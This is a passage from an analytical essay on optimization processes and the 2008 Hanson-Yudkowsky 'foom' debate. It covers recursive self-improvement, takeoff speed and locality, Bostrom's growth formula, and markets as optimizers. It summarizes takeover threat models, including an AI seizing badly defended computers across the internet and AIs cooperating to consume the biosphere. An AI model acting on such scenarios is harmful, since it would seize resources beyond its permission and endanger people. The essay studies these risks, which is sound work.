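The reason for expecting a sudden jump was recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself, over and over. Yudkowsky set out the argument most fully in June 2008, in an essay then called *Optimization and the Singularity*. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later reprinted it as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* in the volume that collects their debate. In outline, it runs:

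1. We can separate what an optimization process makes from how the process works. A cat is immensely complicated, but the process that made it is simple: genes mutate and recombine, and some leave more copies than others.
2. Natural selection improves its products far more than it improves itself. Cells, DNA and sexual reproduction did change how selection works, but a good programmer could think of changes like these in the first ten minutes of designing a system.
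3. Human beings are in a similar position. Writing and science let knowledge build on knowledge, but the brain that does the thinking is much the same as it was when farming began. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it.
4. Optimization on Earth has therefore proceeded at a roughly constant rate within each era, even while its products improved faster and faster. Yudkowsky calls the part that stays fixed the protected level.
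5. An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would have no protected level doing the optimizing. The laws of physics would stay the same, but they wouldn't determine how the AI looked for improvements.
6. Each improvement could then make the AI better at finding the next one. A weak AI would get nowhere, just as a chimpanzee would if you told it to rewrite its brain. But a sufficiently able one would progress in a way that looks nothing like Earth's history so far.

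One objection is that improvements get harder to find, so each equal step might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection exerted a roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and still produced human intelligence, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each step. But that was an outside process improving brains up to the human level, and we can infer much less from it about how hard the next steps are for a brain or machine already at that level. He concedes that the whole argument is by analogy, and that such analogies are good for qualitative predictions at best.

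Most of the argument doesn't need a single system. Natural selection works on populations, and human knowledge accumulates only because people pass it on to one another. How quickly improvements get harder to find depends on the improvements, whoever is looking for them.

The claim that a self-improving AI would have no protected level doesn't require the AI to be one program, although Yudkowsky describes an AI with a full understanding of its own source code. It is enough if whatever does the optimizing can improve every part of itself that matters. An AI that designs a better successor would meet this condition, and so would a thousand AIs that design one another. A company of humans would not, because it can change its rules and replace its staff but can't redesign their brains. This seems to be the essay's best reason for treating institutions differently from AI, but it stops applying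 once AIs do most of a company's thinking and help to design their own replacements.

The assumption of a single system matters more when we ask what goal the improvement serves. If thousands of AIs in rival organizations improve one another, technology might advance extremely quickly without any one goal determining the result. To conclude that one goal will control the future, you also have to assume that the improvements stay within one system, which Hanson disputed, and that the system's goal survives the rewriting.

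The risk chapter contains a good illustration of growth without a goal, although Yudkowsky uses it to make a point about speed. In December 1942, physicists under Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction by slowly piling up layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction could sustain itself only if each fission triggered at least one more on average. Yudkowsky says there is likewise a huge difference between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in all (1 divided by 0.0006) before the sequence dies out. At 1.0006, the average number of improvements in each round grows without limit, doubling about every 1,156 rounds, which is very fast if each round takes a machine a fraction of a second. But a nuclear pile has no preferences, and the reaction takes place in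 a vast number of separate atoms. Runaway growth requires each step to trigger more than one further step on average, and that could happen in one machine or across an entire industry.

### A model, a utility function and some objections

Yudkowsky published *My Naturalistic Awakening* three months after the essay on recursion. In it he describes a process that squeezes the future, and a few paragraphs later he pictures "sensory information surging in, motor instructions surging out". In the middle, a model connects possible actions with their outcomes, and a utility function scores the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machine steers the future somewhere else.

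None of the three examples behind Yudkowsky's general concept fits this picture completely. Natural selection and the imaginary effect from his story have neither senses nor a model of the world. Human beings have both, but Yudkowsky didn't think they had consistent utility functions. He was describing an AI that somebody might build, which is a legitimate special case of an optimization process. He didn't argue that every powerful process must work this way.

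The picture did change his mind about the goal system he had designed for an AI in 1997. He now saw that an AI with that goal system would have killed everyone for no reason, by turning everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. A reader complained that he hadn't explained how the new insight led to this conclusion. Presumably the connection is that, if the utility function is a separate component, a machine can be extremely capable whatever its aim, and being capable wouldn't make it notice that the aim was pointless.

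Besides denying that every mind is an optimization process in this sense, Roko argued in the comments that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become utility maximizers. Roko also argued that a mathematically simple design isn't necessarily one we should build, because human values might not fit the formalism, and compared the idea's appeal to that of a shiny new hammer, which makes everything look like a nail.

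A commenter named Richard asked for an example of a mind that wasn't a utility maximizer. Roko offered a universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that alternates between them forever. Whichever state scores higher, the program keeps leaving it. Another commenter, Shane, replied that the program perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to alternating and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that this function scores whole histories, and that if we allow such functions, every agent is trivially a utility maximizer. A reader addressed as Carl pointed out that the standard theories do score histories. Someone who values pleasure, for example, can't judge the world by a single instant, because pleasure takes time.

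Both sides seem to be right, which makes utility maximization less useful for identifying dangerous systems. An economy and a river both maximize utility if we can score histories however we like, but people often don't if we can score only states, and an AI might not either. The idea becomes informative only when we restrict the scores, for instance by requiring that they help us predict what the system does next.

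Yudkowsky replied that not all minds are good optimizers and that his other posts should make it obvious that he didn't regard humans as expected utility maximizers. He also mentioned a problem in Friendly AI, how to preserve people's self-determination, that is hard to express in those terms. "Still, the insight is the insight", he added, but he didn't say why a mind that modifies itself should become a utility maximizer.

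Other readers took up that question. One expected the first AI to be a mass of hacks, full of old code that was hard to remove. A machine with limited resources has to decide how much effort to spend on a decision, and then how much to spend on deciding that, so sooner or later it has to take a shortcut. This commenter thought that such an AI would make more mistakes and be less likely to improve itself explosively. Another answered that AIs would come closer to the ideal as their resources grew, and that irrational ones that ran about in circles would sell badly. The point about sales relies on the market rather than on anything inside the AI, because customers' choices would select for machines that behave like good optimizers.

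One comment, which nobody in the thread replied to, returned to the wider concept of optimization. The commenter observed that a whole population creates languages without any one person planning them, and that science is also an optimization process, so "we live inside many mind-like processes" and often don't mention it.

### An agent by definition

Two years later, the Institute published a short summary of its case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) write mostly about "AIs" in the plural, and argue that superintelligent AIs could be dangerous without hating humans. Such AIs might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own purposes, including the energy people need to live. AIs that developed under evolutionary pressure would put reproduction ahead of keeping humans alive.

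When they turn to the solution, they write mostly about a single AI. The challenge is to select, from the space of possible minds, "an AI that prefers to be Friendly". They argue that this might be feasible because an AI's code runs on an almost perfectly predictable chip. Nobody can guarantee what will happen when an agent meets the outside world, but it may be possible to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. Inspecting Deep Blue can't show that it will beat Kasparov, but might show that it searches for winning positions. One can't inspect a society's aims in the same way. Institutions appear in the paper mainly as things to improve so that society handles the risk better. The exception is a warning that the danger could come partly from competition itself, since the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win an AI arms race.

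The paper also bears on Roko's question about self-modification. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that many AIs will converge towards maximizing some goal, citing the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. They add that Gandhi would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people, and that most utility functions should be stable for a similar reason. This explains why a system with a consistent goal would try to keep it, but doesn't show that a system without one would acquire one, which is what Roko doubted.

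Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, a co-author of the 2010 paper, then made the agent part of the definition. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) defines intelligence as an agent's capacity to optimize efficiently for its own preferences across many domains. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition included efficiency and many domains but didn't mention an agent. By his definition, natural selection had very little intelligence. The 2012 definition doesn't apply to natural selection, or to anything else whose preferences we can only infer from its results.

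*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long report that Yudkowsky published in 2013, returns to the question of how many systems would be involved, with a section of about six pages on whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed. But his public argument still relies on one superhuman AI. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, also of MIRI, is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which implies that building it once is enough. ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats* reports his remark, in a podcast interview, that something very powerful and indifferent to you generally destroys you, whether on purpose or as a side effect. Taken on its own, this would be as true of a powerful institution as of a machine. It closely resembles his description of natural selection in the risk chapter as something that neither hates you nor will leave you alone.

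### What is improving now

In 2008 no AI could do AI research, so nobody could compare the argument from recursion with a real case. By 2025, AI companies were using AI to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, if AI took over AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably. The systems of early 2025 still struggled with longer and less clearly defined tasks, but Forethought suggests that later ones might handle the whole research cycle on their own, from framing questions and designing experiments to building and testing new AI systems.

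Helping with research in this way differs from what the AI in the 2008 essay would do, which is study its own source code and rewrite itself. An existing model helps a company write the code and prepare the data for the next model, but the existing model needn't change. People decide much of what to attempt, and the training runs on chips that may come from other firms. The company as a whole improves from one round to the next, including its staff, models and hardware. By the measure's own logic, that whole arrangement produces each new model, however much of the code AI writes.

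The parts that don't improve limit how fast the whole process can go. If people still do a fifth of the work, and take as long over it as before, the process can't become more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. In the 2008 essay's terms, the staff are part of the protected level, and so are chip factories, at least until AI can speed them up too.

If humans do less of the work of improving AI, it may get harder to say whether a company or a single agent is doing the improving. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that once someone had written the software for a powerful AI, there might be enough hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. Unlike a company's employees, who have different upbringings and aims, copies of one model have all had the same training, so a short description of the model's preferences might predict the behaviour of a hundred thousand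 copies quite well. By Yudkowsky's test, they would then count as one optimization process. But if the copies worked for rival customers under different instructions, the same description might predict very little about what they did together.

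## The world economy: the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The world economy produces inventions, spreads them and pays for the next ones, and nobody directs the whole of it. It is therefore an obvious candidate for a distributed optimizer, an optimization process made of many parts, none of which needs to hold the goal of the whole. In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether the next great jump in the world's abilities would come from the whole economy or from one AI inside it. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts, with many of the comments. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden growth in ability.)

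Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it would be almost unprecedented in impact and risk, and that somebody should work on making it friendly. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this chance at under 1%, and believed Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Near the end of the debate, Hanson concluded that the sticking point was locality, meaning whether rapid improvement would stay inside one project or spread through a community of developers.

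### Growth that spreads

Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing an odd business plan. In the plan, a company called UberTool has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It will keep the improvements to itself, use each version to build the next, and enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson wrote that tools sometimes improve one another in rapid bursts, but that no more than three such bursts had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

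The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But the tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

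Hanson's three bursts were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth nearly 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. He thought these trends suggested watching for another jump within a century, to a growth rate two or three orders of magnitude higher. Starting from 15 years, that means a doubling time of somewhere between five days and eight weeks. So Hanson wasn't predicting slow change. (He also gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.)

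But Hanson expected the gains to spread. One form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but farming and industry produced much less inequality between early and late adopters. He attributed this mainly to leaks of information. He listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. For example, if firms buy parts from one another, the winner's success also enriches its suppliers, and if they share technical standards, they can copy one another more easily. The gap will be wider if quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones.

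Yudkowsky agreed with all of these and added recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's computers helped people edit and share documents, but people still had to think of the next tool. Engelbart's failure is therefore decent evidence about small teams with good tools, but rather weak evidence about tools that can do the team's job.

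### Two ways of keeping score

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to measure. Hanson looked at population and resource use, while Yudkowsky looked at how improbable the resulting designs were.

Yudkowsky explained the difference with the first molecule that could copy itself. Suppose such a molecule had a $10^{-30}$ chance of forming by accident, and then made ten billion copies. Someone examining objects at random would now find the pattern with probability $10^{-20}$. That is a big increase, but he thought it mattered far more that some of the copies contained errors, and that a few of those were better at copying themselves. He wrote that "what really matters isn't the production, it's the search". A better design also need not increase production. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy each day. It could displace the old wolves and leave the forest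 with fewer wolves than before.

The same distinction applies to an economy, where growth is at best a rough guide to how much optimization is taking place. A country that builds a second steelworks identical to the first has grown without finding anything new. A rival company's better weapon may be remarkably well designed and still leave everybody poorer.

Hanson objected that growth can at least be checked against history. He tried to derive a prediction from Yudkowsky's argument about recursion. If changes in how optimization works matter most, the biggest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson didn't find this pattern. The jumps to humans, farming and industry seemed to him similar in size, and writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't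 help farmers much.

Yudkowsky answered that farming hadn't even crossed his mind as a major innovation. He thought it mattered because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people and later produced a surplus that let some of them specialize. He proposed breaking down the speed of optimization into the quality of the options nearby, the resources available for searching and the efficiency of the search, but he thought these would be hard to infer from the fossil record or economic statistics. Hanson replied that if the abstractions didn't connect to history, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky responded that he needed much less precision to predict a sharp break than to estimate a doubling time.

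I think Yudkowsky was right that production and search are different, but the distinction didn't give him a way to measure search. Hanson had numbers for the economy, though they measured production rather than search.

### One system or many

On 2 and 3 December, Yudkowsky gave his reasons for expecting one system to pull ahead. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that adding more minds is a poor substitute for making one mind bigger. A human brain has around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do a human's work. Likewise, a thousand scientists who read different papers and talk to one another are not like one scientist who has read everything and can connect it directly, because speech carries little of what each one knows. If separate brains worked better, he wrote, evolution would have given humans "four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other". A commenter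 pointed out that evolution had no smooth path to a four-headed human, so the absence of one proves little.

The chimpanzee example shows that numbers can't always make up for ability, but the relevant comparison is between one AI and an economy full of capable people and machines. That September, Yudkowsky himself had said that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. Hanson thought complex systems needed good structure but also a lot of accumulated content, meaning the many small, modular things a system has learned, including what to pay attention to. He thought a large community would accumulate this content faster than a loner.

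Yudkowsky's next reason was speed. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that has worked out how to improve itself but needs fifty years to make the changes. It then takes over badly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Even if 10,000 times as much hardware makes it only ten times faster, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement also runs on the larger system. He also pointed out that processors perform two billion steps a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. He suspected that a well-designed AI could think much faster than a person even with less total computing power.

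Hanson found the mathematics of this growth unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the usual result is still steady exponential growth. Equations that include only two of these factors and leave out the rest, along with diminishing returns, can easily produce infinite growth. For a real foom, the loop would have to be much stronger than everything that slows it down. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* made the related point that the growth constant in its equation for compound growth can take any value, so the equation doesn't determine whether growth is fast or slow. Yudkowsky thought that the range of speeds convenient for humans was narrow, like the range of temperatures we can live in, and that an AI would probably be too slow or too fast to fall within it.

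Yudkowsky didn't insist on a takeover within days, and wrote that his core argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of.

### Would AIs trade with one another?

"Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky's post of 3 December, describes what he took to be Hanson's most likely path for AI, while warning that he might have it wrong. In this scenario, many specialized AIs, each excellent in its own field, trade knowledge and skills. None of them surpasses a human at everything, but they and their owners share a burst of growth.

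He doubted that such specialists could exist. A program can beat people at chess using methods that are useless for anything else, but human-like performance in biological research needs hypotheses, long-range planning and abstract ideas. A machine that had those could learn many other jobs. He compared a machine that could do such research but no other job to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs or dishwashers. Hanson had expected something close to such specialists. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he wrote that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single module that could pass for a human in conversation.

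Yudkowsky also thought AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and neither can easily use what the other builds on that concept. This is a problem even if both run the same code, and a worse one if their designs differ. In 2008 a programmer could buy a database of chess games, but not ready-made understanding to plug into a new program. An AI would find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI with a different design, so the improvements, and whatever they led to, would tend to stay with the AI that made them.

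Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was generalizing from academic visionaries, who have little reason to make their systems compatible. He said that commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. He pointed to Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, as an attempt to build content that others could use. He conceded that Cyc might not start a community of developers who shared their work.

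The remaining question was whether a leading project would need the rest of the world. Yudkowsky imagined a nanotechnology factory that could build almost anything from atoms, including more factories. At present, somebody who demonstrates a 50% better computer chip in a laboratory still needs a chip factory and its suppliers to manufacture it. If production took minutes, and human minds running as software did the research 10,000 times faster than we do, a fifty-minute lead would give the leader nearly a year of extra thinking. Yudkowsky said he didn't expect this scenario to happen, and used it to show that races become less stable as competitors take over their own supply chains.

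Hanson called such independence a dream of autarky, or self-sufficiency. Small groups that cut themselves off become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. Yudkowsky objected that computers didn't send hard calculations to distant specialized processors, even though information is easy to send. That was a reasonable observation in 2008, but it is much less true now. People use AI mostly by sending requests to data centres full of specialized chips, which the companies running the AI often buy or rent from somebody else.

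By 7 December, Hanson suspected the dispute was mainly about how much depends on an AI's architecture (its basic design) and how quickly one project could find important architectural insights. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would multiply its ability by about a million. He thought even this would be nowhere near enough, and that AI research showed endless variations on a few old designs instead of a dense series of breakthroughs. If AIs improved mostly by accumulating content, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

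### A shared takeoff could still leave people out

Yudkowsky thought people would still be in danger in Hanson's scenario, even if AIs traded most of their improvements. "The humans are not out of the woods," he wrote. AIs could not install those improvements in a biological brain, so people would be like a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. Employing people might not even be worthwhile, because a machine that thinks thousands of times faster would have to spend what felt like a year explaining an idea, and would then get a slow and probably wrong answer.

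In a comment a few days earlier, Yudkowsky had gone further, writing that many unfriendly AI projects might develop in step, trade with one another, reach a compromise and "eat the biosphere" together. In this threat model (an account of what causes a harm, how, and under what conditions), no single system gets ahead. The harm requires only a group of AIs that can cooperate without people and don't care about them. Locality mattered to his forecast and to how one might prevent a catastrophe, but he did not think that spreading power among many AIs would be enough to prevent one.

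Hanson trusted institutions to protect people from AI. He expected machine minds to begin as emulations, software copies of individual human brains, and thought they wouldn't exterminate humans because doing so would threaten the property rights that kept peace among the emulations. For other AIs, he suggested requiring developers, like owners of pit bulls, to show that they could pay for any injuries, perhaps through insurance. Insurers who feared large claims would then test the AIs and slow development where necessary. Property rights protect people only as long as AIs can't take people's property without endangering their own, and insurance couldn't compensate for human extinction.

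### Wealth, power and intelligence

Hanson's objection about wealth and power, which he had raised a month before the main debate, matters more for an economy than for a single mind. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence. You can get a new iPhone by designing one or by buying one from a company that employs good engineers. The measure gives the same number of bits either way, because the result is the same improbable object.

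After a brief first reply, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in posts on 28, 29 and 30 October. In the first, he added his requirements of efficiency and breadth. The breadth requirement does little to exclude wealth, because money is useful in nearly every domain. Somebody with a billion dollars can get a house designed, a disease studied and a lawsuit won without knowing anything about architecture, medicine or law.

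Efficiency, the result divided by the resources spent, is a better measure. The billionaire's house loses most of its score, while the talented architect's low-budget house keeps its score. But you then have to add up money, time, materials and other people's work in a common unit. The obvious unit is price, which already reflects what everybody else in the economy knows how to do. Efficiency then measures how much better someone does than the market would for the same money. That is useful for comparing two architects, but you can't apply it in the same way to the world economy, which has no larger market to buy from.

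In the post of 30 October, Yudkowsky allowed that a whole economy might do something like optimization, by arranging itself to earn a high return on investment. He noted that this caused a problem for his formula, which assumed a central preference ordering that an economy doesn't have. He suggested that inflation-adjusted money values might be a good proxy.

Yudkowsky had considered the economy as an optimizer and identified the missing input just before the debate, in which he argued that a single AI would outrun the economy. His answers distinguish a clever person from a rich one fairly well. But his proxy uses wealth to rank the economy's results, so it no longer separates wealth from optimization power.

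### Yudkowsky's second attempt

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the disagreement in terms of returns on investment. He returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile, used $k$ for the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to, and described three cases:

- If $k$ is below 1, each gain buys a smaller one and progress fizzles out. Millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one of them.
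- If $k$ is slightly above 1, growth is roughly exponential, as it has been for the world economy. Any one AI is insignificant beside seven billion people, so AI improves mainly through the economy's contributions. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed that it was a fair summary.
- If $k$ is far above 1, an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, and its abilities explode.

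He also said he preferred the word "agency" to "agent" because it could include well-coordinated groups. The question about growth could therefore apply to a population of AIs as well as to a single one.

On locality, he asked why the leading country doesn't get further and further ahead if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%. He explained that China could easily import what others had already discovered, while chimpanzees couldn't acquire our ancestors' genetic improvements and fell further and further behind. So increasing returns don't produce a single winner unless something also stops the others from copying.

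Yudkowsky still leaned towards a local explosion, mostly because he expected very large returns. In a deliberately extreme example, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, and the runner-up is unlikely to find the trick in that time, however open the industry is. But he had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, and he said this "shifted me significantly toward thinking that the ecological scenario is not completely unthinkable". He added that the outcome might be close enough to depend on policy.

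### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used a simple formula for the speed of such a change. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives it as:

$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \dfrac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Yudkowsky uses "optimization power" to mean the improbability of the result, while Bostrom uses it to mean the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system. That effort can come from the system itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world, so the formula can cover both Hanson's economy and Yudkowsky's AI.

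To see how it works, let $c$ be the effort from outside the system, $I$ the system's intelligence, and $k$ the difficulty (not the $k$ of the nuclear pile). Choose units in which one unit of intelligence supplies one unit of effort, and keep $c$ and $k$ constant. Then:

$\dfrac{dI}{dt} = \dfrac{c + I}{k}$

If the system starts from zero, the solution is:

$I(t) = c\,(e^{t/k} - 1)$

Suppose $c$ is 1 and $k$ is ten years. After one year the system's intelligence is 0.105, close to what the outside effort would have achieved alone, so growth looks linear. It reaches 1 after about 6.9 years, when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as the outside effort does. It reaches 6.4 after twenty years and about 147 after fifty, by which time it doubles roughly every $k \ln 2$, or 6.9 years. Doubling the outside effort would double the system's intelligence at every date but wouldn't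 change that doubling time.

This is ordinary exponential growth, and it doesn't produce a single winner. If two isolated projects have the same $c$ and $k$ but one started a year earlier, the leader stays a year ahead, and the total effort behind it, $c + I$, is always about 10.5% greater than the effort behind the follower.

The result changes if intelligence also makes the next improvement easier. Suppose the difficulty is $k/I$ instead of $k$, and ignore outside effort, so that $dI/dt = I^2/k$. With $k$ again equal to ten, a project starting at 1.1 reaches infinity after 9.1 years, when a rival starting at 1 has reached only 11. In this model a 10% lead becomes enormous, although the equation must fail before that point because nothing real becomes infinite.

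Sharing has the opposite effect. If both projects can use their combined effort, they improve at the same rate, and any initial gap becomes small compared with what they have both gained. A project that leaves a pool of a hundred equal projects gives up 99% of the effort behind its improvement, assuming that their efforts simply add up, which they wouldn't quite, since people duplicate one another's work. To win on its own, it would need returns large enough to make up for that loss.

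The formula doesn't specify how recalcitrance behaves, which is most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. In the reading group's discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one participant found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. The participant argued that spare hardware and unused content might give an AI a sudden boost, but only once, and that developers had probably used up much of both already, so the case had to rest on a huge increase in effort. A contributor to *Why AI may not foom*, another online discussion, observed that a program running at 25% of the greatest possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice, and that further gains have to come from hardware. Another comment in that discussion complains about people who treat schematic equations like these as if they meant something. The complaint seems fair when applied to forecasting a date, but too harsh when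 the equations are used to find out which assumptions matter.

### How the arguments look in 2026

Hanson's view that content matters has held up well. He told Yudkowsky that an AI would need some way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could create human-level intelligence. Training a general-purpose network on text that nobody has organized for it is much closer to that idea than to Cyc. Yudkowsky was closer to right when he said that intelligence was about being able to learn many things, not about storing parsed sentences.

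Yudkowsky was also right that AI would not remain a collection of narrow specialists. One model can write software, translate a contract and discuss a biology experiment, and companies adapt the same model to many different jobs. Human brain emulation, which Hanson guessed would come first, has not arrived.

So far, the evidence on sharing favours Hanson. The leading AI companies use related designs, many of which descend from the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google published in 2017. They hire one another's staff and buy chips from some of the same suppliers. A developer can also train one model on the answers of a second, which transfers some of what the second has learned even if the two have no internal concepts in common. Several companies have stayed within months of one another in capability, and developers who release their models for anyone to download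 have not been far behind.

These conditions could change. The leading companies publish less about their methods than before, and they temporarily withhold some of their strongest models. AI also does a growing share of the work of improving AI, so more of the effort in Bostrom's formula comes from inside each company. If that makes further improvements much easier to find, a lead of a few months could become far more valuable.

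The world economy hasn't yet made the jump that Hanson's series suggested. It still grows at about 3% a year, doubling roughly every 23 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, forecasts that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The dangers it covers include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that depend on AI, and races to seize resources in space. Most of these could arise in Hanson's world of many competitors as well as in Yudkowsky's world of a single dominant AI.

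## Markets: whose preferences does a price system serve?

The Singularity Institute's early writers rarely described markets as optimization processes. Their standard examples were natural selection and human minds. Yudkowsky doesn't use markets as an example in *Optimization* or *Measuring Optimization Power*, the two posts where he defined the measure. His comment about nuclear power plants mentions an economy, but as a store of knowledge and skill rather than a system of buying and selling.

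In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky considered using market prices to add up unlike resources, but objected that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", so a society with stupid hedge funds would get stupid valuations. He added that if we take prices as given, we can't ask how smart a human economy is, because a more powerful system might value the same resources quite differently. The next day he came closer to calling an economy an optimizer, remarking that it might do something like optimization. One reader went further, commenting that if humanity had to submit to a simple optimization process, capitalism would be the best bet.

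### The 2011 discussion

In January 2011, a LessWrong user called Konkvistador asked *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* Konkvistador took for granted that evolution and human intelligence were optimization processes, and wanted to know whether markets were a third kind. One argument against was that companies merely undergo survival of the fittest. Another was that a market only organizes human intelligence. But one optimization process can contain another, so Konkvistador tentatively suggested that a process counts separately if it can work without the other, as evolution can without intelligence.

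The most detailed reply rejected both the comparison with evolution and the suggested condition. Evolutionary theory deals with things that replicate, whereas economics deals with agents that trade. A market can't exist without participants who try to satisfy their preferences within a budget, but this commenter still thought it qualified. The system as a whole produces highly non-random outcomes, and they aren't a simple property of any one trader. (Konkvistador's condition would also rule out a research team, which can't work without intelligent people in it.)

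Another commenter found the question strange, arguing that people designed markets to distribute resources well. That proves little, since people also design things that don't work, and many markets developed without a designer. A better response was to ask what markets maximize and why anyone should consider those things special.

Much of the thread was about whether water flowing downhill, which increases entropy, is an optimization process. A user called Timtyler argued that it is, as is the whole world. An opponent replied that a quantity can rise without anything maximizing it. For example, global production could grow every year without the world economy optimizing production. A third participant agreed, but pointed out that biologists and economists do something similar when they infer fitness from past reproduction, or preferences from past choices, and then use them to predict what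 happens next.

This participant proposed that an optimization process should be retargetable, meaning that one can change its target while its mechanism stays the same. Natural selection takes a population in a new direction if the environment changes, and the same reasoning leads a person to different choices if their tastes change. It is much harder to change what counts as downhill for water. Timtyler answered that water can find the low points of arbitrary functions of one or two variables, presumably if somebody shapes the surface, and that no standard definition of optimization included retargetability.

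Both objections seem fair, so retargetability probably doesn't mark a sharp boundary. But markets are very retargetable. If people stop eating beef, farmers move into other products without needing to know why. A tax on pollution changes what factories make and how they make it. Moving money from some people to others also retargets a market, even if nobody's tastes change.

### How prices can optimize without an optimizer

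The detailed reply in the 2011 thread relied on what economists call the first welfare theorem. Under certain assumptions, a competitive market in equilibrium, with supply equal to demand for every good, has a Pareto-efficient outcome. This means that no other feasible allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The main assumptions are:

- Buyers and sellers are too small to influence prices.
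- Everything people care about has a market, so nobody suffers from pollution, for example, without being able to charge for it.
- People know what they are buying and choose what they prefer among the things they can afford.
- Everybody would always like at least a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose some other allocation of the same goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the market's prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could spend, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they spent, since otherwise they could have afforded something slightly better than what they bought. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible because they consist of those same goods.

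Each person looks only at their own budget and the prices, and nobody compares whole allocations, yet the result has a property that none of them aimed for. The commenter also listed convex and continuous preferences among the assumptions, though economists need those mainly to prove that an equilibrium exists. They called the assumptions "ludicrously unrealistic" for markets of humans, and thought the theorem showed only that market forces do something interesting.

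John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has given a more mechanical account by comparing competitive markets with backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. Training requires knowing how much a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would change its final error. Backpropagation calculates this by working backwards from the output, multiplying each step's effect by the result already calculated for the step after it.

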